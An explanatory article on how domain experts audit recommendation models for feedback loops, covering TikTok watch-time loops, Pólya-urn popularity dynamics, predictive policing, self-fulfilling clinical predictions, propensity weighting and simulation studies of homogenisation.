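# Expert audits of recommendation models: finding feedback loops and training the people who look for them

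## What a recommendation loop is and what an expert audit does

A recommendation model is software that ranks or proposes items or actions for a person, such as the next video, a news story, a school exercise or a drug dose. Most of these models learn from records of what people did with earlier recommendations, so a model's past output helps produce the data it learns from. An early mistake can then appear in that data as a success. In an expert audit, people who know the subject, such as clinicians, editors or teachers, examine what the model recommended and what happened next to try to catch this and other faults.

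### One loop, followed round once

TikTok, the short-video app, opens on a "For You" page that plays one recommended video after another. Suppose a new user comes across a video about losing weight and watches it to the end. The system records a completed view whether she was interested, appalled, or not paying attention. TikTok (2023) describes finishing a longer video as a strong indicator of interest, with more weight in the ranking than the viewer and the creator being in the same country. The system therefore raises its estimate of her interest in weight loss and shows her more videos about it. She finishes some of those too, and the system counts these views as confirming its estimate, even though that estimate led it to show her the videos.

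An invented example shows where the confirmation comes from. On Monday the feed plays her 100 videos, 10 of them about weight loss, and she finishes 5 of the 10. On Tuesday it plays 40 about weight loss and she finishes 20. Her completed weight-loss views have quadrupled only because the feed played four times as many, and she still finishes half of them. A model that relies on the count will raise its estimate again on Wednesday, unlike one that relies on the completion rate.

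Real feeds combine many signals, and outsiders do not know the weights, but watching does seem to matter a great deal. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching videos personalised the feed more than following their creators did, while watching only part of a video had little effect. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reports that people with eating disorders are slightly more likely than others to engage actively with dieting content and much more likely to have it in their feeds. The reviewers take this gap as a hint of a self-reinforcing loop that runs on passive signals such as watch time. It is only a hint, because a difference between two groups does not show whether the viewing or the supply came first. Regulators have taken an interest in the same cycle, most recently in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily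 finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (November 2026).

### The parts of the loop

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the cycle into three stages: the system collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the model serves recommendations that affect what users do next. The log is the record that passes from users to the model. In its simplest form, it is a list of triplets, each with a user, an item and a label. The label may be explicit (a rating) or implicit (a view, a click, a purchase).

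If a log of this kind has no entry for a user and a video, the user may have disliked the video, or the system may never have offered it. To tell which, an auditor needs data on exposure, meaning how often and in what position an item appeared, as distinct from how often anyone chose it. The auditor also needs the trajectory, which is the sequence of recommendations and responses for one user, patient or item over time, because it can lead to a different conclusion than a snapshot. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. A comparison of end states suggested that heavier reliance on recommendations made individual consumption more varied. But when they held reliance fixed and followed consumption over time, variety fell under every model they tried.

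A feedback loop exists when a model's output changes the data that the model later trains on or takes as input, and so changes its later output. In the weight-loss example, her viewing history is an input to the model, so her feed can shift in one sitting without retraining. Later retraining can spread the effect to other people, since the model may now predict that users like her will finish weight-loss videos.

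Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part of the process that the decision feeds back into:

- The features, meaning the model's measurements of a person. Viewing time is one, and it depends on what the system offered. This loop closes even if the person's interests never change.
- The training data. A lender learns about repayment only from applicants who got a loan.
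- The person. News recommendations may shift the reader's opinions.
- The outcome. A high interest rate, set because the model predicted default, makes default more likely.
- The pool of people. Speakers whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, and their speech drops out of the data.

Several of these can run at once in the same system.

There is a compact mathematical statement of the problem. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review work on "performative prediction", the name that Perdomo and colleagues gave to predictions that alter what they predict. Write θ for the model's settings, ℓ(z; θ) for its error on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. The quantity of interest is then

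PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution D. Here the distribution also depends on θ, so the average error can fall either because the model predicts people better or because it moves them towards behaviour it already predicts well. An accuracy figure alone does not distinguish the two.

### Three things that look like a loop

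A fixed bias skews recommendations without reinforcing itself. Suppose someone mislabels a batch of diet videos as cookery, and everyone who likes cookery gets too many of them. If the excess stays the same month after month, and would be the same whatever users did, there is no loop. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list seven biases that can enter at particular stages and separately discuss how the cycle amplifies them. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because correcting the labels removes the fixed bias, whereas a loop may have spread the error into the viewing histories and the training data by the time anyone finds it.

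The second look-alike, a real preference that the model has learned correctly, is harder to rule out. Some people want weight-loss videos, and a feed that fills up with them is working as those users want. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), researchers gave each automated account an interest and had it engage with matching videos. The feed reinforced that interest strongly, typically within the first 200 videos. This is good evidence that the feed amplifies interests, but the recommendations also matched the interests the accounts were set up to have.

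With human users the distinction is even harder to draw, because recommendations can change what people prefer or what they report preferring. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered the predicted ratings that users saw. The ratings users gave after consuming the item moved in the same direction. A preference in the log is therefore not an independent check on the model. Following people over time does not by itself show which influences which. Griffiths and colleagues discuss a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive content, and both increased. The analysis did not separate change within each student from differences between students, so it is unclear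 whether either drove the other in any one person.

The third is change in the outside world. Interest in dieting rises every January regardless of what any feed does. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital example, an ageing population changes the mix of patients in a model's data without any influence from the model, whereas a triage model that alters which patients turn up has changed its own data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls change caused by the model performative drift and the other kind intrinsic drift, and says that a system may have both together. This is probably the usual case, and it is one reason why telling loops from their look-alikes takes particular tests, often with some randomly chosen recommendations.

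### Loops that do no harm

A behaviour is loop-prone if it tends to strengthen itself once people act on it. Such a behaviour can still be what everyone wants, as when a listener who likes jazz gets more jazz and is content.

Some loops remove errors. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform on which two groups of users had the same average interest in an item, but the system's initial measurements understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced a new observation of what users clicked, which updated the measurements, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared. Engineers call a loop that amplifies a disturbance positive, or reinforcing, and one that dampens it negative, or balancing, regardless of whether the result is good.

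Fybish and Susnjak use two hospital examples throughout their review. In the first, a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The prediction led to the care that made it wrong, and everyone benefited. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, the team withdraws life-saving treatment and gives supportive care, and the patient dies. Even the first loop, which is benign, needs watching, because the hospital's data now contain high-risk patients who did not return. A model retrained on those data without a record of the follow-up could start to rate such patients as safe, and they could then lose the care that kept them well.

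### Auditing, approving and monitoring

In an expert audit, domain experts judge a recommendation model by reviewing a sample of the recommendations it has already made. They are qualified in the subject of the recommendations, but not necessarily in machine learning. The audit produces a finding about the model, such as "it escalates dieting content for users who show signs of illness", along with the cases that support it.

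A pharmacist who accepts or rejects each suggested dose before the patient receives it does a different job from an auditor. She decides about one patient, under time pressure, and usually sees only one step of the trajectory. She is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. Her approvals may also enter the log, and if the next version of the model is trained to treat each acceptance as a sign that the suggestion was right, her review becomes part of the feedback loop. Auditors can show automation bias too, but they can compare many cases and examine the approvals themselves.

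Automatic monitoring software computes figures on every recommendation, such as the share of each feed taken up by its largest topic, and raises an alarm when a figure crosses a threshold. It covers all the traffic, which no panel of clinicians could, but somebody has to choose the figures beforehand. A monitor that counts videos tagged as dieting will miss the same message under another tag. Presumably it is sensible to combine monitoring with expert audits, so that auditors can use the monitoring results to find unusual regions of the data and use their own findings to suggest what to monitor next.

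### What the expert knows and does not know

Posts tagged as recovery content can contain material that promotes eating disorders. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of eating-disorder recovery content on TikTok, set out to identify such material in posts with recovery hashtags. Griffiths and colleagues cite interviews in which people with eating disorders describe recovery content sliding into material that romanticises illness or invites comparison. A count of topics would show a feed that moves from dieting to "recovery" as improving. A clinician who watches the videos may disagree, and may also see that the same feed would be harmless to most people but dangerous to a particular patient. The domain expert's role is to judge whether a pattern makes sense and whether it does harm. Patients also have some of the knowledge needed. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues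 (2025) interviewed 17 young people in the UK with experience of disordered eating about what it is like to have a feed full of such videos.

The expert usually does not know how the data arose. She cannot tell from the feed whether the patient searched for a topic or the model introduced it, what else was available, or when the engineers last retrained the model. Griffiths and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe a feed's output but not the pathways that produced it, which are somewhat opaque even to the designers.

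The mortality model shows how badly this can mislead a competent reviewer. A physician who later reads the charts finds a prediction that the patient would die, a humane decision to stop aggressive treatment, and a death. Every step looks defensible, and the model looks accurate. Her medical knowledge might lead her to doubt that a particular patient was beyond help, but she cannot tell a good forecast from a self-fulfilling one because the charts contain no patients with the same prediction who kept receiving treatment.

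### How to tell whether an audit is any good

Suppose a service holds a million trajectories and 10,000 of them contain a harmful loop. An auditor reads 500 at random, of which about 5 will be faulty. If she flags 4 of the 5, her sensitivity, the share of faults in the reviewed material that she flags, is 80 per cent. If she also flags 50 of the 495 trajectories without faults, her false-alarm rate is about 10 per cent. Because faults are rare, only 4 of her 54 flags are correct, even though both rates seem respectable.

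Coverage is the share of all faults in the system, including those in material nobody reviewed, that the audit finds. Here it is 4 in 10,000. Such low coverage may not matter much if all the faults have one cause, such as an excessive weight on watch time, because four good examples could be enough for an engineer to find it. It matters a great deal if the faults have many unrelated causes, or if they cluster among a small group of users whom the sample missed.

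Reliability is how far independent reviewers, or one reviewer on two occasions, reach the same judgement on the same case. When reliability is low, the finding depends on who did the audit. High reliability does not make the finding correct, since two physicians can agree perfectly while both mistaking the fulfilled prophecy for an accurate forecast. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because somebody has to know which cases are faulty before the reviewer starts. One solution is to mix seeded cases, which contain a known fault, with ordinary ones.

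Most of the evidence on how well experts would find feedback loops is indirect. Simulations, in which the researcher knows whether a loop is running, can show how loops behave. Experiments have tested whether people notice faulty recommendations and whether training helps them find faults. Researchers and regulators have examined live platforms, and case reports describe loops that staff caught or missed. Studies in fields such as medicine have measured how often expert reviewers agree and how much they overlook. Few studies appear to have given domain experts realistic audit material and asked them to find a feedback loop, so most of the available figures come from related tasks and may not apply to these audits.

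## How a loop shows in the data

A feedback loop is a causal relation across time, so no single recommendation can reveal one. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example with two film viewers. One likes drama and horror, the other drama and science fiction. By chance, the system starts by recommending a drama to both, and both rate it highly. It infers that they like drama, recommends more of it and collects more high ratings. An editor who checked any one of these recommendations would be right to approve it, since both viewers like drama. But the system ends up treating two different people as identical, and it has no ratings that could correct this because it never recommended anything but drama to either of them.

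Reading a viewer's whole trajectory helps, but somebody who likes only drama would have the same trajectory. To tell the two viewers apart, an auditor needs to know how each responds to a film outside the pattern. A system that chose at random might offer both of them a science-fiction film at the second step. Only the viewer with broader tastes would rate it highly, and the difference would then appear in the data.

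Krauth and colleagues model successive rounds of recommendations and ratings as one causal chain. True preferences also affect every rating, so the logged ratings reflect both what people like and what the system recommended. The usual practice is to pool ratings from all dates as if each batch were independent of the last, which is correct only if the recommendations are completely random.

### Two videos and an urn

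Suppose a service has two videos, A and B, with one click each. It shows one video at a time, chosen at random in proportion to past clicks, and viewers are equally likely to click on either when it is shown. The next click is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, then A has two of the three clicks and gets two-thirds of the displays. After two new clicks, the tally is 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3, each with probability one-third. (A reaches 3–1 with probability 1/2 × 2/3, and each of the two routes to 2–2 has probability 1/2 × 1/3.) Likewise, after 100 new clicks, A is as likely to have gained none of them as 50 or all 100.

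Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Each click is a coloured ball, and each step involves drawing a ball at random and putting it back with another of the same colour. In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a random value. If each video starts with one ball, that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of two equally good videos ends up with more than 90 per cent of the clicks.

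If the two videos start with m and n clicks, the first video's final share of clicks is a draw from a Beta(m, n) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(m−1)(1−x)^(n−1). Extreme results are much rarer when the videos start with more clicks. If each starts with 100, the final share falls between about 43 and 57 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. Early clicks therefore matter far more than later ones, so an auditor who suspects this kind of loop should look closely at the period just after an item's launch.

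The result changes if one video is slightly more appealing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that the share of the item with the higher rate then tends to 1, however small the difference between the rates (10 and 11 per cent, for example).

However, the eventual outcome can take a very long time to arrive. With those rates, the ratio of B's clicks to A's grows roughly as A's clicks to the power 0.1. By the time A has a million clicks, B's advantage has multiplied the ratio by only about 4, and luck in the first few clicks can easily outweigh that. If each video starts with one click, the worse one would still be ahead about one time in five. So a large lead in a real log is weak evidence about which item people prefer, whether or not the theorem applies.

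### The urn as a model of police patrols

Ensign and colleagues modeled predictive policing software, which uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In their model, a ball is a recorded incident. The patrol goes to a district with a probability equal to the district's share of the records, and officers discover crime at the district's true rate, but only in the district they are patrolling.

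They ran the model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. One district had 609 past incidents on record and another had 7, although estimates of actual drug use gave 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.36 in the second. Patrols sent in proportion to crime would have gone to the first district 61 per cent of the time, but in the simulation they ended up going there all the time. When the model compared two districts that both had many recorded incidents, patrols again ended up going to only one, although its proportional share was 56.7 per cent.

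Records that do not depend on patrols, such as residents' calls, reduce the error. When calls and discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first district of the second pair a long-run share of about 60 per cent, which is close to the true figure. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts and that patrols do not affect what they report. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that reporting is noisy and skewed by area, and without the assumption their remedy might not work either.

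The remedy is to discard records in proportion to attention. If patrols go to a district 90 per cent of the time, the software discards 90 per cent of what officers find there and only 10 per cent of what they find in the other district. With this rule, the urn converged to the right shares. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial product, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records and repeating the simulated year 300 times. Without the rule, its patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the right values; with it, they fluctuated noisily around those values. These results come from a model of policing and do not establish what happened on Oakland's streets, but they are a good reason to read any count together with the exposure that produced it.

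### Clicks per display

The simplest way to do this for recommendations is to divide clicks by displays, much as the completion rate did in the weight-loss example. Here is an invented log for two items:

| Item | Displays | Clicks | Clicks per display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% |

By clicks, A is four times as popular, but per display there is nothing between them.

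An equivalent method divides each click by the probability that the service would display the item, which statisticians call a propensity. A's 400 clicks divided by 0.8 make 500, and so do B's 100 divided by 0.2. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers many versions of this method and reports two recurring weaknesses. The method needs correct propensities, and its results can vary a lot from sample to sample. For example, if the service displays an item once in 1,000 times, every chance click on it counts as 1,000.

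Displays are not all alike, either. People tend to look at the first few items in a list and ignore the rest, so an item further down may be on the screen without anyone seeing it. Chen and colleagues add that position also affects judgement, since users trust the ranking and may overrate whatever is at the top. Splitting the same log by position could give this:

| Item | Position | Displays | Clicks | Clicks per display |
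|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top | 600 | 360 | 60% |
| A | Lower down | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| B | Top | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| B | Lower down | 150 | 60 | 40% |

B now does better than A in both positions. The totals did not show this because A had the top position in three-quarters of its displays and B in only a quarter.

Even this comparison may be unfair, because the service chooses who sees each video. Perhaps it put B at the top only for 50 people who had already finished several similar videos. If so, the 80 per cent applies only to enthusiasts. The auditor can split the log again by type of viewer, but eventually some of the cells will be empty. If the service never displayed A to people without a known interest in its subject, the log doesn't show how they would respond, and weighting cannot help because the propensity is zero.

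### What a random-exposure sample adds

In a random-exposure sample, the service picks its recommendations at random for a small share of cases. An item in this sample has no systematic connection with its position or the viewer's history, so clicks per display are directly comparable. Chen and colleagues describe an early demonstration of the difference random selection makes. Marlin and colleagues asked users to rate randomly selected items and compared the results with ratings of items users had chosen themselves. People had mostly chosen to rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate something they found particularly good or bad.

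An analyst can use the same sample to evaluate a model that nobody has used yet. The analyst keeps the random cases in which the random choice matches what the new model would have chosen, then averages the responses in those cases. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) credits this method to earlier work, which showed that it gives an unbiased estimate for any model.

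The number of displays needed depends on the size of the difference. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the service needs about 80 random displays of each item to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 80 and 60 per cent. For a difference between 11 and 10 per cent, it needs about 15,000 of each. A large platform could collect that many quickly, but a hospital or school might never do so.

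Random recommendations are usually worse, and Chen and colleagues list harm to the user's experience and to the operator's profit as the main drawbacks. In medicine, nobody could choose treatments at random from the whole pharmacy, though it may be acceptable to randomise between options that clinicians consider equally good. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* proposes a less harmful method. Many current systems already choose partly by chance, so ordinary use continuously produces very small experiments. These would become usable if the system also logged, for each interaction, a specific alternative to the chosen item and the relative probability of the two. According to the paper's literature review, existing methods log the probability of the chosen item but neither of these.

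A random-exposure sample measures people's current responses, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. It also tests only how exposure affects responses, not how responses affect later exposure. Auditors could test both halves of the loop together by picking items at random, giving them extra displays for a week and then stopping. If the system continues to display those items more than comparable ones, the extra exposure has reinforced itself. In the urn, such a boost has a permanent effect, but in a system that ranked only by clicks per display, it should fade.

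Such comparisons work less well where users influence one another, a problem known as spillover. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes spillover as a core limit on randomised trials in social media. If people who received the boosted items pass them on to people who did not, the two groups become more alike and the effect looks smaller than it is.

### When the logs cannot settle the matter

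Without any randomness, even a complete log may not reveal whether predictions affect outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this problem for a model that turns a person's features x into a prediction ŷ, after which the person has an outcome y. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have given them. They prove that the log does not determine M when the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Everyone with the same features received the same prediction, so there is no one to compare them with.

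A lender provides an example. Let x be an applicant's existing debt on a scale from 0 to 1, let the model predict a default risk of ŷ = x/2, and let the log show that a share x/2 of such applicants did default. Applicants with higher predicted risk pay more interest, which could itself cause defaults. Now consider the equation

y = (1 − α)·x/2 + α·ŷ.

If α = 0, debt causes all the defaults, and if α = 1, the prediction does. Since ŷ equals x/2 in every row of the log, every value of α fits perfectly, and collecting another million rows would not narrow down α.

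Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the log can be enough. One is randomness in the predictions, whether or not anyone added it for this purpose. Another is a model that responds to the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does, so that its quirks act a little like random variation. The last is a model with only a few possible outputs. If a risk of 0.80 triggers a higher interest rate, applicants at 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly identical but get different treatment, so a jump in defaults at the threshold points to the prediction as the cause. All three require the operator to have recorded the predictions at the time. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, stresses the same requirement and still describes identification from observational data as an important practical obstacle.

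An auditor can also compare data from before and after a change of model version. In the simple case, a prediction shifts the outcome by α times its own size. A predictor trained on data from the old version then has extra squared error under the new one, equal to α² times the average squared difference between the two versions' predictions. If those predictions differ substantially and no extra error appears, they probably have little effect on outcomes. However, other things tend to change at the same time as the software, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

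Krauth and colleagues are more optimistic about logs, arguing that a recommendation loop runs only through the system's estimates of preferences, so an operator who knows how those estimates became recommendations can reweight the data to remove the loop's influence. The method improved recommendations in their simulations, but it needs the probability of each recommendation given everything the system had recorded by then, which an outside auditor will rarely have. The theory of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues is simpler than most real feeds because it assumes that predictions leave people's features unchanged, while a video feed changes the viewing history that it later uses as input. It seems wise for an auditor to assume that ordinary logs are insufficient until the operator can show where the variation comes from.

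### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Self-fulfilling forecasts of death, like the one in the earlier hospital example, existed in intensive care before AI. When doctors declare a treatment futile and withdraw it, the recorded mortality for that illness rises, which makes the next declaration easier to justify. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, raise this as an objection to statistical thresholds for futility, and warn that AI may make the problem worse by taking in predicted outcomes as data. They still think AI could help resolve disputes about futility under certain conditions.

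A model that causes harm through a feedback loop can stay accurate, so a drop in accuracy may never reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with good predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who do not benefit and leaves out those who would.

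Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's score:

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 afterwards, because the group with the bad forecasts now does even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died within six months. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

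A rise in AUC can also be a good sign. If a hospital that had treated nobody began treating patients with good forecasts, a higher AUC would mean that those patients were doing better. The researchers tabulate eight such cases and find that the meaning of the change depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom the model selects for treatment. A useful model can also lose accuracy, as the readmission model did when follow-up care kept patients well. A reviewer who looked only at accuracy might recommend switching such a model off.

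A calibration check reveals more. It tests whether, for example, 40 per cent of the people with a 40 per cent survival forecast survive. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast for fast-growing tumours was 40 per cent but only 20 per cent survived, so the check would find the discrepancy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has made no difference to outcomes. Either no group's treatment changed, or it changed only where the treatment had no effect. Any model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, can therefore be expected to lose calibration. The hospital may mistake this loss for ordinary drift and retrain the model. The new model will predict 20 per cent for fast-growing tumours, which will match the data, and the discrepancy that could have alerted an auditor will be gone.

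The proofs assume one yes-or-no feature, a previous policy of treating everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. Real hospitals meet none of these conditions exactly, so the table of eight cases is at best a rough guide to what may already have gone wrong. For evaluating new models, the paper recommends looking directly at patient outcomes instead. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is better than looking at accuracy, but other policies may have changed in the meantime. The paper's preferred test is a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not.

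### Traces and their innocent explanations

A loop can leave several traces in the data, each with at least one innocent explanation. The first two appear fairly regularly in simulations. Purchases became concentrated on fewer items under most of the recommenders in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), and individual consumption narrowed over time in the work of Barlacchi and colleagues. Ensign and colleagues modelled the third, which can arise wherever staff check only the cases that a model selects, as when social workers investigate only families with high risk scores. The fourth appeared in the radiotherapy case.

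| Trace | Innocent explanation | Comparison that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Rising concentration: a few items take a growing share of clicks | The items are better, or an outside event has made them popular | Clicks per display in a random-exposure sample. If the leading items do no better there than the rest, appeal does not explain their lead |
| Narrowing trajectories: a person's recommendations cover fewer and fewer subjects | The person has found what they like, or has a temporary need such as an exam | Responses to randomly chosen items from outside the narrow range, for this person and for similar people whose early recommendations differed by chance |
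| Labels that exist only where the model pointed | The model pointed to the right places and there is little to find elsewhere | A check of randomly chosen cases with low scores, or records that arise independently of the model |
| Good accuracy with worse outcomes | Patients were sicker than before, or another part of their care changed | Outcomes for caregivers randomly assigned to work with the model, against outcomes for those working without it |

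## What simulated recommenders reveal about loops

Most of the comparisons that distinguish a feedback loop from harmless explanations are hard to make on a live service, because nobody knows what its users would have chosen under a different feed. In a simulation, the researcher can set each artificial user's true preferences, hide them from the recommender and later check how well the recommendations matched them. The researcher can also run the same users through the same period twice, once with the loop and once without it. But the users do only what the researcher programmed them to do, so an apparent discovery about loops may just reflect the researcher's assumptions about people.

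### Do loops make everyone consume the same things?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each item had a fixed utility for each user, which the recommender never saw. The users themselves knew about 98 per cent of it, and at each step they took the item with the highest value of

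known utility × (position in the list)^(−0.8).

An item in tenth place therefore had to be about six times as attractive as the item in first place.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each one with the person the system considered most similar. They calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people had consumed divided by the number that at least one of them had. Two people who have each watched 10 films, 5 of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable between people with similar tastes, so the researchers subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under an ideal recommender that ranked items by true utility.

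When a recommender trained only once, the overlap between users rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When it retrained at each of 90 steps, the overlap exceeded the ideal under every method except random ordering and kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

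This comparison is weaker evidence against the loop than it looks, because the recommender that trained once had 50 steps of initial data without recommendations, while the one that retrained had only 10. The link with lost utility also has another possible explanation. A recommender that describes everybody with a few numbers will fit people with unusual tastes badly and group them with others, even if it learns from perfect data.

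Krauth and colleagues tested this more directly by training two versions of one recommendation method, one on ratings of its own recommendations and the other on ratings of randomly chosen items. Both versions made personalised recommendations, so any difference between them came from the training data. In a simulation with users and films fitted to ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, the version inside the loop gave people more similar recommendations. But in their implementation of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the version trained on random data gave people more similar recommendations, so the loop had apparently made recommendations more varied.

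It helps to split the excess overlap into two parts. Write H for the average overlap between users:

H(own data) − H(ideal) = [H(own data) − H(random data)] + [H(random data) − H(ideal)].

The first bracket is the loop's effect, and the second is the method's effect on users without a loop. In an invented example, the overlap is 0.10 under the ideal recommender, 0.18 after training on random data and 0.15 after training on the system's own data. The final overlap is 0.05 above the ideal, but the loop's contribution is −0.03. An auditor who saw only the excess would blame the loop for it, even though the loop reduced the overlap.

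The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, since Chaney and colleagues measured what users consumed and Krauth and colleagues measured what the system recommended. Still, homogenisation alone cannot prove that a feedback loop exists. To test for one on a real service, the operator could train one copy of the model on a random-exposure sample and another on an equally small part of the ordinary log, then compare the two. The samples should be the same size because Krauth and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data can matter more than the loop.

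### Popular films and minority tastes

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from about a million real MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the data and offered each user a list of films. Simulated users accepted films from the list, and the system added those films to their profiles. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three methods tested. The recommendations also covered less of the catalogue.

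The paper gives a short derivation of why this happens. If a log has D records with average popularity P, and the recommender adds K records with average popularity P + θ, the new average is

P + Kθ/(D + K).

If a log holds 100 records with an average popularity of 50 and gains 10 with an average of 60, its average rises to 50.9, and the next round starts from there. The amplification is steady only if θ is always positive, meaning that the recommendations are always more popular than the log, as the derivation assumes. A recommender that favoured obscure films would lower the average by the same formula.

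The women's profiles moved further from their starting point than the men's did, and towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. However, the simulated users accepted films according to each film's position in the list, so no woman could turn down a film because she disliked it. Mansoury and colleagues say that the drift changed the system's picture of these users, not their intrinsic preferences. If a profile has drifted in this way, a reviewer who compares recommendations with the user's recent history will find a good match despite the drift, so it would be better to compare them with the earliest history available.

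### Two simulated years of shopping and music

The 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues is closer to a working service. It starts from the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music site. Eight recommenders ran for 24 simulated months, retraining at the end of each month. The researchers varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the person chose from a pool of generally popular items (40 per cent), items from their own history (40 per cent) and unfamiliar items (20 per cent).

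The Gini coefficient measures concentration. It is 0 if every item gets the same consumption and close to 1 if a few items get nearly all of it. In the Amazon simulation, under the recommender with the largest effect, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In a small sample of products, raising adoption of recommendations from 20 to 80 per cent increased purchases of coffee by 36 per cent and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86 per cent. The overlap between customers more than doubled under three of the recommenders.

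Homogenisation was weaker among music listeners. Concentration changed little with adoption, and overlap rose by at most 15 per cent. ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items which often occur together in people's histories, even brought new listeners to niche music. The researchers attribute the weaker homogenisation to the much larger and more fragmented catalogue, which had 9,254 artists for 366 people.

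The choice of recommender matters as much as the data. In the same group's *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, moving from no adoption of a recommender to full adoption had effects on the overlap between Amazon customers that ranged from a 33 per cent fall to a 110 per cent rise, depending on the method. Adoption barely changed the variety of purchases among the tenth of customers who bought least, so an audit sample with many occasional users could miss an effect that is obvious among regular ones.

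The finding that individual variety falls over time needs more caution. Barlacchi and colleagues report the fall at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. At zero adoption nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations cannot cause the decline. A more likely cause in that case is that people keep choosing from a pool of things they and everyone else have already bought. Higher adoption changed the level of variety at the start, but the later decline looked much the same.

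Part of the fall may be simple arithmetic, because the Gini coefficient is calculated from a person's accumulated history. A shopper whose first three purchases are coffee, bread and soap scores 0. If her habits stay the same and she has bought coffee 60 times, bread 30 times and soap 10 times after 100 purchases, she scores 0.33. Her score rises without any narrowing in what she buys, because three purchases are too few to show how often she buys each item.

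This simulation also cannot show whether people lost anything they wanted. Its formula for choices made without recommendations includes an item's popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise, but no lasting measure of how well the item suits the person. The simulation represents individual taste mainly through past purchases, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

### Recommenders built on language models

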